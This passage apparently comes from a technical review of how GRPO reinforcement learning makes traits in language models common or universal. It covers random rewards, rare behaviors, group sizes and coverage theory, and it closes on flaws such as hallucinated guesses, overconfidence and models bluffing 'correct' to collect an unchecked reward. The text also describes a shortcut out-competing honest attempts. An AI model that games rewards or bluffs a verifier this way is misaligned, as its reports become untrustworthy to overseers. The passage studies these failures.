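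Those are average dynamics, but Geodesic also simulated training with small groups of samples, starting with the two good behaviors equally likely. Whichever behavior the program happened to sample more in the early steps became more likely to be sampled again, and different runs ended with different behaviors dominating. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced this variation between runs. So a trait can become nearly universal by luck, and a developer who repeats the run may get the opposite trait.

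A model can learn a common behavior before a rare one that earns more reward. In another simulation, honest attempts earned 0.8 on average and a shortcut earned 1. When the shortcut started out rare, the model first learned to make honest attempts, but with enough further training it switched to the shortcut.

Geodesic says explicitly that none of this proves the same thing happens in language models. The simulations have three behaviors and one task, and the exact dynamics depend on each behavior having its own logit. That last assumption matters a lot for shared traits. In the table above, failures are a separate behavior, so the more common solution is also more frequent among successes than among failures. The claim of certainty appears in both successes and failures, so if whether the model makes it doesn't depend on how the model solves the problem, being common gives the claim no advantage.

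Barzdukas and colleagues produced a similar effect in a real, if contrived, language model. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob" with about equal probability. Alice answered questions with one label correctly and refused those with another label, and Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on the first label alone, with a reward for correctness, raised the probability of "Alice" to 1. Refusal became universal on questions with the second label, and accuracy on them fell from 40 percent to zero, although the questions were the same apart from the label. The reward did not depend on the name, and the reinforcement learning prompts included none that Alice refuses.

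### Uneven weights on a shared opening

Advantages sum to zero, but the updates need not, because the original GRPO formula divides each rollout's contribution by its length.

Suppose a group has two correct answers of 100 tokens and two wrong ones of 200, and all four open with the same sentence. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. On each token of the opening, the correct answers contribute 2 × 1/100 = 0.02 and the wrong ones −2 × 1/200 = −0.01, for a net push of +0.01 before averaging over the group. If tokens in all four answers had equal weight, the net push would be zero. If the correct answers were 200 tokens long and the wrong ones 100, it would be −0.01. The quality of the opening doesn't affect the push in any of these cases.

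Fontana and colleagues prove that, in general, the push on a shared opening is the sum, over all rollouts, of advantage times weight. In their comparison of methods, GSPO, a variant of GRPO, also divides by each answer's own length. Dr. GRPO and DAPO remove this length bias by giving every token in a group the same weight.

It is less clear whether such pushes accumulate. If the opening is unrelated to length or correctness, an answer with a different opening would get the same weighted push on average, and the effects on the opening would cancel over many groups. When 99% of answers share the opening, many small increases in its probability are offset by a rare large decrease, so a short run might include only the increases. If the opening tends to come with short correct answers, the bias is systematic, unless the opening's probability is exactly 1, where the gradient is zero.

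The optimizer can also carry a change further than the current batch justifies. Fontana and colleagues show that AdamW, the usual optimizer, keeps moving parameters in their recent direction even after clipping has removed the reward's gradient.

### Training on random rewards

Random rewards provide a cleaner test of what the algorithm does by itself, because their expected policy gradient is zero. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, 2025) nevertheless reports that GRPO with random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of math problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

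The model wrote code more often as its score rose. According to a blog summary of the work, also titled *Spurious Rewards* (2025), it wrote Python code in 65 percent of its solutions before training and in over 90 percent afterwards, whatever the reward. This model was more accurate when it wrote code. The gains did not appear in Llama and OLMo models, which either did not write code or were not helped by it.

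Shao attributes the shift to clipping. With the usual limit of 20 percent, a token with probability 0.05 can rise only to 0.06 before it stops contributing to the update, while a token at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. A token above 0.83 can never reach the upper limit, since its probability would have to exceed 1. Clipping therefore limits increases in rare choices but not in nearly universal ones. Oertell and colleagues found the same preference for already likely choices in a problem with two options of equal value, where GRPO favored whichever was more likely at the start and the plain policy gradient favored neither. On math, though, their GRPO runs with random rewards improved under one random seed and got worse under another.

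Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping explains the accuracy gains. When they trained the same Qwen model on random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. Turning clipping off often improved accuracy, and leaving it on could reduce accuracy. They argue instead that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because its answers are mostly right.

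But Chen and colleagues find that clipping affects diversity, which they measured as entropy. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many outputs. Under random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. For a choice between two options without clipping, they calculate that entropy falls on average when the likelier option's probability is below about 82 percent and rises when it is above. So a very common trait may become less common under random rewards without clipping, but the effect is small because it scales with the square of the step size.

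Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 percent of each, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random-reward training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

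Memorization cannot fully explain the gains, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found them on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model, on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of its main pretraining and the other from slightly later, after the developers had switched to higher-quality data. On rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points on average over 16 runs and the earlier one gained 0.6. On rollouts from the later checkpoint, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. The gap must come from the model being trained, since the samples and rewards were the same for both checkpoints.

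Individual runs varied widely around the averages. The later checkpoint started at 13.5 percent, and its best run on the earlier checkpoint's rollouts reached 80 percent, so most of the 16 runs must have gained little or declined. *Checking the Checkers* calls the cause of the gains an open question, and it still seems to be one. For an auditor, the change in coding style matters more than the cause of the accuracy gain, because it shows that a trait can go from common to nearly universal without any reward for it.

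### How falling diversity makes a trait universal

Useful rewards also reduce diversity. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) ran GRPO on a small set of possible outputs, three of them equally correct, and tracked the probability of every output. The correct output that started with the highest probability appeared in more samples, received larger total updates and eventually took most of the probability.

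*Echo Chamber* (Zhao and Pehlevan, 2025) found a similar narrowing in language models trained from scratch on known mixtures of math data. Whether trained with PPO, GRPO or a method that imitates successful samples, the models converged on one dominant style of output from the pretraining data. Models of different sizes settled on different styles even when trained on the same mixture, so a developer can't assume that a habit that stayed in the minority in a small test model will stay in the minority in a larger one.

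This affects when a correction can work. In the toy example, the alternative solution appears in 57 percent of groups early in training but in only 10 percent once the success rate has reached 99.9 percent, so a penalty on the more common solution has far fewer comparisons to act on if it is added late. A trait that every sample shares by the end of a run may therefore have been easy to select against earlier.

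### Traits that arrive through a judge's scores

So far the trait has been visible in at least some answers, but in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained models on text that could not contain it.

Kim and Choi had student models write lists of invented syllables or of numbers. A judge, usually a copy of the student with an added preference for one animal, scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. The rules blocked the animals' names, and the student received only these scores from the judge. After 80 GRPO steps in groups of eight, Kim and Choi compared the student's preference between two animals with that of a second student, whose judge preferred the other animal.

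The experiment covered 46 usable combinations of student, judge, text type and animal pair. In 17, the student's preference shifted toward its judge's animal by a statistically significant margin. The shift disappeared when only the part of the score on which the two judges differed was removed, although the students changed just as much in other ways. This is strong evidence that the judge's preference caused the shift.

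Every training answer lacked the trait, so the trait's covariance with the advantage was zero in every group. The trait still spreads through the model's parameters. Reinforcing some lists also happens to make the student favor a certain animal, and the judge's preference slightly raises the scores of those lists. In the syllable lists, for instance, judges favored strings that shared letters with their animal's name.

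The effects were small. The relative likelihood of the two names typically differed by about 7 percent between the paired students. The names that students actually wrote changed in only two combinations, and neither change was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge was a larger model or came from a different family, as in many practical setups.

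They repeated the test with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the last step, the student's preference had shifted in six of twelve combinations, toward the judge's disposition in four and away from it in two. A harsh judge made one student more likely to describe itself as harsh, but the choices implied by its answers moved by no more than about one percentage point. The runs included a KL penalty, but it did not prevent the transfer because such a small shift requires little movement from the starting model.

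### What holds a trait in place

The KL penalty resists larger changes, but it resists removing a common habit far more than making it universal. Suppose the reference model shows a habit 99 percent of the time. If training makes the habit universal, the divergence for that choice is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. If training reverses the proportions, so that the habit appears 1 percent of the time, the divergence is about 4.5, roughly 450 times as large. With *DeepSeekMath*'s coefficient of 0.04, the penalty for removing the habit is about 0.18, which is noticeable next to a reward of 1, while the penalty for making it universal is almost zero.

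Training can stay close to the starting model even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, science questions and tool use. They compared GRPO, with no KL penalty, to fine-tuning on supplied answers. At similar performance on the new task, the GRPO models scored nearly as well as before on unrelated benchmarks, while the fine-tuned models' scores fell much more.

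GRPO stayed close to the starting model because it trained on the model's own samples, not because it learned from failures. Training on those samples can only shift probability among outputs the model already produces. On the science task, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers stayed about as close to the start as GRPO did, while a method that used negative examples from another model drifted further. The benchmarks measured skills, so this is indirect evidence about habits such as overconfidence, but the same mechanism should preserve them.

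Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards and under idealized conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the policy that always succeeds and has the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. That policy keeps the original proportions among correct answers, so a habit present in 99 percent of the initial successes would still be present in 99 percent at the end.

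This conflicts with the toy model, in which the ratio between two good solutions grew from 3:1 to 74:1, because the two results idealize training differently. The proof alternates between reweighting the policy toward successes and fitting the model to the reweighted policy. That procedure treats equally good answers alike, whereas the toy model follows the raw gradient on the logits, which favors common behaviors. Real training, with shared parameters and AdamW, matches neither exactly, and the collapse in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* supports the toy model only for small tables of outputs.

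Measured by KL divergence, the conflict is also smaller than it looks. In the example, eliminating failures while keeping the 3 to 1 ratio gives a divergence of 0.92 from the start, and also dropping the rarer solution raises it to 1.20. A model can therefore stay fairly close to where it began while losing a minority behavior, possibly the one the developer would have preferred.

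## How rare the better behavior can be before training misses it

Once a habit dominates, the behavior a developer prefers may appear in one sample in a hundred, or one in ten thousand. A training run can include a hundred thousand rollouts or more, so even a rare behavior gets some chances to earn a higher reward. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many chances are enough for training to reinforce the behavior. They built a small artificial world where they could set how rare the better behavior was and calculate the best possible play.

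### The locked-chest puzzle

In a text game, a locked chest blocks the exit of a room, and two tools, such as a key and a hammer, lie next to it. The player earns a reward of 1 for getting out within a step limit and 0 otherwise. On a normal chest, the key works 80 percent of the time and the hammer never does. On a changed chest, the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failed attempt produces the same message, "nothing", so the player can't tell from one failure which kind of chest it is.

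If 5 percent of chests have changed, the probability that this one has, after k failures with the key, is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

The probability is 21 percent after one failure, 57 percent after two and 87 percent after three. On the last attempt, the hammer is the better choice once the probability passes 44 percent, so the best player tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

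The researchers generated all of the models' training text. Each corpus held 9 million games by a scripted player that switched tools with exactly the probability above. The researchers trained small models on these corpora from scratch, and most of the models had 10.7 million parameters. The models copied the player closely, choosing the hammer with 56 percent probability after two failures. GRPO then made their choices more decisive, raising the probability of the hammer to 77 percent after two failures and lowering it from 22 to 10 percent after one, when switching is still premature.

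To make the switch rare, the researchers gave most of the games to a second scripted player, which keeps using the key until it has failed four times. By then it is too late to win within the step limits used in reinforcement learning. By varying the mix of the two players, they lowered the frequency of the switch after two failures from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000. They then ran GRPO, without a KL penalty or division by the standard deviation, for 200 steps of 512 attempts each.

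The experiment tested nine rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. In 138 of 210 runs, the model did not learn to switch from the usual tool to the hammer for any rule. It learned to switch for all nine in 53 runs, and for some of them in only 19. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions, the model learned it for more than half of the rules in 21 of 30 runs. At about 1 in 114, it did so in 10 of 30 runs. At 1 in 232 or rarer, it did so in none of 90, and training cut the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half.

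Near the boundary, the outcome seemed to depend on chance. The same starting model could improve with one group size and fail with another, so a single failed run is weak evidence that training cannot produce a behavior.

### Counting successful groups

A group pushes the model toward the hammer only if at least one attempt switches to it and wins. Let q be the chance that a single attempt does this, which one can estimate from the model before training. In M groups of G attempts each, the expected number of groups with at least one such success is

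M × (1 − (1 − q)^G)

because (1 − q)^G is the chance that a group has none. If q differs between problems, the chances for the individual groups are added up instead.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted a curve to the outcomes of 400 runs, relating a run's chance of taking off to its expected number of successful groups. The chance was 10 percent at about 10 expected successful groups, 50 percent at 35, and 90 percent at 80.

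The count also explains the failures at 1 in 232, where the original budget provided too few successful groups. With four or eight times that budget, 15 of 20 runs took off, close to the predicted 15.1. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 400 runs the curve is based on probably include these 20. But the runs show that the behavior could be learned and had been too rare for the original budget. For a switch ten times rarer, the count predicts that a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have a 50% chance of taking off.

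Smaller groups worked much better, probably because they spread the attempts over more problems. With the most frequent switch and 102,400 attempts in every run, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4 or 16, 3 of 10 with groups of 64, and 1 of 10 with groups of 256. Groups of 256 cover only 400 problems, about 20 of which involve a changed chest. Winning after two failures takes six moves, and the step limit was 4, 5, 6 or 7 with equal probability, so success was possible in only about 10 of those 20. Groups of 4 cover 25,600 problems, and success after a changed chest was possible in about 640 of them.

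This is surprising, since regrouping the same number of rollouts barely changes the expected update. The researchers argue that a second winner adds little to a group whose update already favors the hammer. But without division by the standard deviation, two winners in a large group produce almost twice the update that one does. A more likely reason is that large groups concentrate the successes in fewer steps, and the optimizer limits how far one step can move the model. That can't be the full explanation either, because the group count remained the best predictor when the researchers removed gradient clipping or replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent.

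Repeating problems also helped, because each repetition is a new group with another chance of success. In the cleanest comparison, the number of groups of 4 stayed fixed while each problem appeared 1, 4, 8, 32 or 64 times. Out of 10 runs at each setting, 6, 6, 8, 10 and 10 took off, respectively, although the count predicted about 6 at every setting. The count uses the chance of success before training, but practice raises that chance. After 100 steps with each problem seen eight times, the chance of success on those problems was six times its initial value. It also rose 2.5-fold on separate evaluation problems, so the models were not just memorizing answers.

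Restarting training discarded that progress. A single long run took off for 9 of 10 seeds, but with the same budget split into eight fresh starts, only 3 of 10 seeds had even one run that took off.

### Working out a budget

Suppose a developer can run 102,400 rollouts, either as 12,800 groups of 8 or as 1,600 groups of 64. If the better behavior succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on every prompt, a group of 8 contains at least one success with probability 1 − 0.999^8, or about 0.008. The expected number of such groups is then 12,800 × 0.008 ≈ 102. The table gives the other cases.

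| Success chance per attempt | 12,800 groups of 8 | 1,600 groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 on every prompt | 102 | 99 |
| 0.0001 on every prompt | 10 | 10 |
| 0.05 on 2% of prompts, 0 on the rest | 86 | 31 |

The first and third rows have the same average success rate. Group size hardly matters when every prompt has the same small chance of success, because a group rarely contains two successes, but it matters a lot when the successes are concentrated on a few prompts, as in the puzzle. In that case the developer should use rollouts to try more prompts or repeat the useful ones, instead of making groups larger.

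The threshold of 35 applies to one game and one training recipe. A lower learning rate or plain gradient descent raised it two- to threefold. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, or using a strong KL penalty raised it by a factor of about 1.5. Models from 1.3 to 85 million parameters showed no detectable difference, but the fitted curve did not predict results for recipes outside the range already tried. OLMo-3-7B, a model of more practical size, could not play whole games reliably enough for reinforcement learning. The count is therefore more useful for comparing budgets, or for spotting a hopeless one, than for predicting success at a particular number.

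Counting how often the better behavior appears in samples helps predict whether training will reinforce it only if the reward favors that behavior. When the behavior succeeds on problems where the usual approach fails, each success gets a higher reward than the failures in its group. But if the reward checks only correctness, a correct answer that expresses doubt scores the same as a confident correct one, so the number of doubtful answers doesn't predict whether training will make them more common.

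### Learning an action the model never tried

In one run of the puzzle study, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. This is a counterexample to the study's title, which suggests that training can't teach an action it never samples. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues explain that successes on the other rules had taught the model a general skill, trying the other tool after the usual one fails.

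Which behavior's prevalence matters depends on how the model generalizes. No sample used the hammer on this chest, but some samples on other prompts switched tools after a failure. Training may still remove a habit that seems universal on one kind of prompt if the model sometimes avoids it on other prompts and the reward favors avoiding it there.

Language models show similar transfer. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training, and with expressions whose structure was new to them. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69 percent on chains of three linked problems after training on chains of two, and 40 percent after training on single problems.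 *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks carries over to the separate skills, but that practicing the skills separately may not be enough for the combination.

Transfer also depends on what the model can already do. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forward, by working backward, or by either method at random. They then trained each version with GRPO in groups of eight. The forward-only models leveled off at about 60 percent accuracy and the backward-only models at about 50 percent. None of them developed the method it lacked, and they showed essentially no improvement on the problems that suited that method. Models that knew both methods reached at least 95 percent in all three runs,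 mostly by learning which one to use.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) reports the same dependence in two existing models. Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B began with similarly low scores on Countdown, but identical training brought Qwen to about 60 percent and Llama to about 30. Before training, Qwen was more likely than Llama to check its results and to abandon an approach that wasn't working.

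Gandhi and colleagues then primed Llama by fine-tuning it on worked examples of these habits, and after reinforcement learning it matched Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked just as well. Examples with empty reasoning, or with filler of the same length, left Llama at 30 to 35 percent. The habits therefore mattered more than the correct answers or the extra text. These runs used PPO, not GRPO, but both train on the model's own samples. The researchers also saw similar performance with other algorithms in informal trials.

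### When the common behavior also succeeds

On a changed chest, the hammer has no successful rival. A better behavior in a real model often does have one, because the model already earns plenty of reward while showing the habit. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often training then misses a rare correct solution. Let μ be the chance that a rollout is correct, and τ the chance that it is correct in the rare way. The chance that a group has both right and wrong answers but no example of the rare solution is

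(1 − τ)^G − (μ − τ)^G − (1 − μ)^G

The first term is the chance that the rare solution is absent. The other two remove the zero-variance groups.

Suppose 48 percent of rollouts are correct in the common way, 2 percent are correct in a rare way, and the rest are wrong. Training misses the rare solution when a group contains both common solutions and wrong answers but no rare solution. The chance of this is 48 percent with groups of 2, 84 percent with groups of 8, 52 percent with groups of 32 and 8 percent with groups of 128. Very small groups often give no update, and very large ones usually include the rare solution. Groups in between often reinforce the common solution without the rare one. In a simplified model, Plyusov and colleagues show that correct solutions missing from a group can lose probability even while the overall success rate rises.

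They trained Qwen2.5-7B on math with different group sizes and measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A high pass@256 means the model can still solve many problems, even if it rarely does. The table gives averages over six math benchmarks.

| Group size | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
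| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Groups of eight lost the most, but this is one sweep on one model, and the formula doesn't predict where the low point falls. The recovery at 32 is compatible with the puzzle result, where larger groups did worse, because the puzzle runs kept the total number of attempts fixed. Here, a group of 32 used four times as many rollouts per prompt as a group of 8.

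### Does the starting model set a limit?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) adds no fundamentally new reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but their starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. The starting models could also solve almost every competition problem that their trained versions solved. Raising the group size from 8 to 32 helped only slightly, but training on a stronger model's answers extended what the model could solve.

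Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model can learn to solve new problems even as the total number it can solve falls. They followed problems that a Qwen math model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. The model became able to solve some of these early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so pass@256 fell overall.

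When the model was updated only on problems whose eight rollouts had all failed, pass@256 rose above its starting level on the harder benchmarks. The training method scored wrong answers −1 and did not subtract a group mean, so it could push the model away from failed attempts even when the whole group had failed. GRPO does subtract the group mean, so this result doesn't show that GRPO can achieve the same improvement.

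A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77 percent chance of failing all 256. Yet in the budget above, the same success rate gave 102 successful groups. A behavior can therefore look absent in a large test and still be common enough for training to find, if it is equally likely on many prompts.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO on 120 competition problems. By 256 attempts the trained model had lost its lead, solving 61.4 percent of the problems against the starting model's 61.6. The researchers then had the starting model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, which was about 4 percent of the text. This recovered about 90 percent of the gain in single-attempt accuracy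 and solved 67.5 percent of the problems within 256 attempts. The trained model's useful choices can therefore be separated from much of its loss of variety, although Zhang and colleagues note that no finite number of attempts can establish everything a model can produce.

The trained model also consistently began its answers with "Alright". Sixteen of its answers had 3.2 distinct openings on average, down from 15.6 before training. Forcing the starting model to begin with that word raised its accuracy from 10.0 to 13.2 percent, so the opening may have spread because it helped.

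The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on when it starts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning from an early pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first been fine-tuned on solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

### The theory of coverage

Theorists describe the starting model's limits in terms of coverage, meaning how much probability it gives to good answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, compare a model π̂ with a target policy π. Their measure is the probability that an answer y drawn from the target satisfies

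π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N

where x is the prompt. Lower values mean better coverage. Suppose the target always gives one particular answer and the model gives it once in 1,000 samples. The ratio is 1,000, so the measure is 1 at N = 100 and 0 at N = 10,000. Roughly, a hundred samples are too few to find the answer and ten thousand are plenty.

Good coverage is provably both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the best. For GRPO, some form of coverage is only thought to be necessary. Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged, but GRPO updates it during training, so a rare behavior can become more common or a skill can carry over from other prompts.

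*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves a more general limit for a simplified class of models that the learner can explore only by sampling. Poor coverage puts a lower bound on the running time of any algorithm in that setting, but not on the number of graded answers it needs. A better exploration method can therefore reduce the number of graded answers, but it still needs enough computation to find a rare answer. Under further assumptions, exploring over several turns reduces that computation, because the model then needs reasonable coverage of each next token and not of the whole answer.

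## Which known flaws survive, and whether this is the reason

A model can keep a flaw because it almost never samples anything better, but flaws also survive for other reasons. Some persist even though the reward penalizes them and the model often produces samples without them.

Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, reports that while training with DAPO, Qwen2.5-32B sometimes worked out the right answer, began an unnecessary double check, and changed the answer to a wrong one. A checker that compares final answers marks such a rollout wrong, so the reward does penalize the flaw. The flaw may survive because double checks also fix real mistakes, which Qwen Pilot saw in the same run. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training favors double-checking in general if it appears with right answers more often than with wrong ones. This explanation is an inference, and testing it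 would require counting double checks in right and wrong answers to the same problems.

### Three questions about a surviving flaw

To judge whether the blind spot explains a flaw, we can ask:

- Did the reward depend on the flaw?
- Did the flaw vary among rollouts for the same prompt?
- Where it varied, did it go together with success?

If every rollout showed the flaw, the lack of variation is enough to explain why it survived. If the flaw varied but made no difference to the score, the reward gave no signal against it. If rollouts with the flaw scored better, training reinforced it, and the reward is at fault. A flaw that varied, lowered the score and still survived needs some other explanation, such as too few comparisons, a KL penalty, or a useful behavior that tends to accompany it.

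A flaw that appears in only some samples early in a run may appear in all of them by the end. Whether every sample shares a flaw also has to be checked on the training prompts. A model trained only on math problems never gets a request for help with a crime, so its groups contain neither refusals of such requests nor compliance with them. Any change in how it handles them has to carry over from the math training.

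Very few studies record how often a flaw appears within training groups, so most of the explanations below are inferred from averages over many prompts. These averages can mislead because a flaw with a prevalence of 50 percent might appear in half the answers to every prompt, or in all the answers to half the prompts.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because most tests reward guessing. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Some answer therefore always has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit.

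"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The example shows how a group of samples can look diverse and still share the flaw that matters, in this case guessing instead of declining to answer. Three samples are too few to establish how common this is.

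Suppose seven rollouts in a group of eight guess a birthday at random and the eighth admits ignorance. About 98 percent of the time, all the guesses are wrong, every rollout scores 0 and the group provides no training signal. In the other 2 percent, one guess is right. GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and gives the admission of ignorance −0.38, the same as each wrong guess.

This reward never counts "I don't know" as a success, so training can only discourage that answer or have no effect on it. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, provides no gradient toward abstaining. That is right but understates the problem, because training discourages abstaining whenever another rollout in the group succeeds. Sampling more abstentions would not help, because training would just have more of them to discourage.

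Kalai and colleagues analyze scoring rules but don't measure how reinforcement learning affects abstention. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measure this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition math problems, and every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer, for example because a necessary number is missing.

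Refusals fell in all four models after training. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30 percent to 8 percent. Across the four models and three test sets, refusal rates after training ranged from 0 to 16 percent.

The blind spot doesn't explain this drop, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct sometimes refused before training. All the training problems had answers, so refusals received no reward. The simplest explanation is that training selected against refusing and the effect carried over to unanswerable questions. Shi and colleagues don't report how refusals were distributed among answers to the same problem, so this is an inference. They also used PPO, not GRPO, although the expected direction of the update is the same.

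In a second set of runs, the researchers replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable versions on which only a refusal earned the reward. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 81 percent of the unanswerable word problems and 94 percent of unanswerable factual questions, a kind it had not trained on. After ordinary training, it refused 1 percent of each. Two other models improved about as much. Refusals were evidently common enough in these three models for training to reinforce them once they were rewarded.

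The fourth model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, barely changed when 10 percent of the problems were unanswerable, but reached a refusal rate of about 90 percent when the share was 30 percent. The model probably refused so rarely at first that it needed more unanswerable problems to produce enough rewarded refusals. If so, the flaw was slower to correct because nearly every sample shared it, but the study did not count successful refusals during training, so it can't confirm this.

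The repair lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, from 90 percent after training without the unanswerable problems to 85 percent after training with them. Another model generated the unanswerable problems, and a manual check found that about 13 percent of its attempts failed, some because the problem could still be solved. Training therefore probably rewarded some refusals to answer solvable problems.

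*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested the Tulu 3 models after each stage of training and found a similar decline in abstention after the stage with verifiable rewards. That stage also used PPO, so the clearest measurements of lost abstention come from a method that does not compare answers within a group.

### Rising confidence in wrong answers

Most of the evidence on GRPO itself concerns calibration, which is how closely a model's stated or computed confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model assigns 70 percent confidence to a set of answers, about 70 percent of them are correct.

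Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on math and tested it on competition problems. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Its overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362. They measured this by sorting answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy wherever confidence was higher.

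Confidence did vary before training, and its variance across all the test answers then shrank. The trait may have become universal during the run, but this variance doesn't show how much confidence differed among the answers to each training problem.

Ma and colleagues suggest how training could increase overconfidence. If the more confident answers to a prompt are more often correct, an update that favors correct answers also favors confident ones, which is hitchhiking. They prove that in an already overconfident model, the direction that improves accuracy conflicts with the direction that improves calibration. The proof assumes that confidence and correctness are positively correlated, and it treats accuracy as a fixed target although training raises it too. It therefore does not establish that overconfidence must grow.

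They also claim that maximizing accuracy without a term to preserve diversity always ends with all probability on one correct answer. This is too strong, because a model that spreads its probability over several correct answers earns the same reward.

*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) measured how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. During both GRPO and GSPO training, accuracy rose but this separation got worse, because the model became more certain of both kinds of answer.

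A third result is closer to the case where every sample shares the flaw. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) started with a model whose confidence was close to 1 on the vast majority of questions. GRPO improved the model's accuracy but barely changed its distribution of confidence. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct decisions reduced the average calibration error to about 7 percent on commonsense questions and 4 percent on content moderation.

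This is what we would expect if nearly all rollouts were equally confident, leaving GRPO no differences to select on. But the supervised fine-tuning loss depends directly on the probability of the correct decision, so it penalizes misplaced confidence even when the model makes the right choice. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether GRPO failed because confidence didn't vary or because the reward didn't depend on it.

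Confidence computed from token probabilities also depends on the model, not just the text. An update can raise the probability of the same answer, so this confidence can rise even if all the sampled answers start with the same value. A written claim such as "I am certain" is part of the text and doesn't change in this way, so the argument about shared traits applies to it directly.

### Bluffing that becomes universal

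Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, followed a flaw from its spread to the point where training could no longer remove it. In one of their tasks, the model reads a program and either calls it correct, or calls it buggy and supplies an input on which it fails. A checker can confirm that the program fails on that input, but it can't confirm that a program is correct. The model receives a reward of b whenever it calls a program correct, without any check, and r when it supplies an input that the checker confirms.

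On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r with probability p, the model's success rate at finding failing inputs, so it earns pr on average. If h is the probability of the honest verdict, the expected push toward honesty from a group of n rollouts is

(n − 1) × h(1 − h) × (pr − b)

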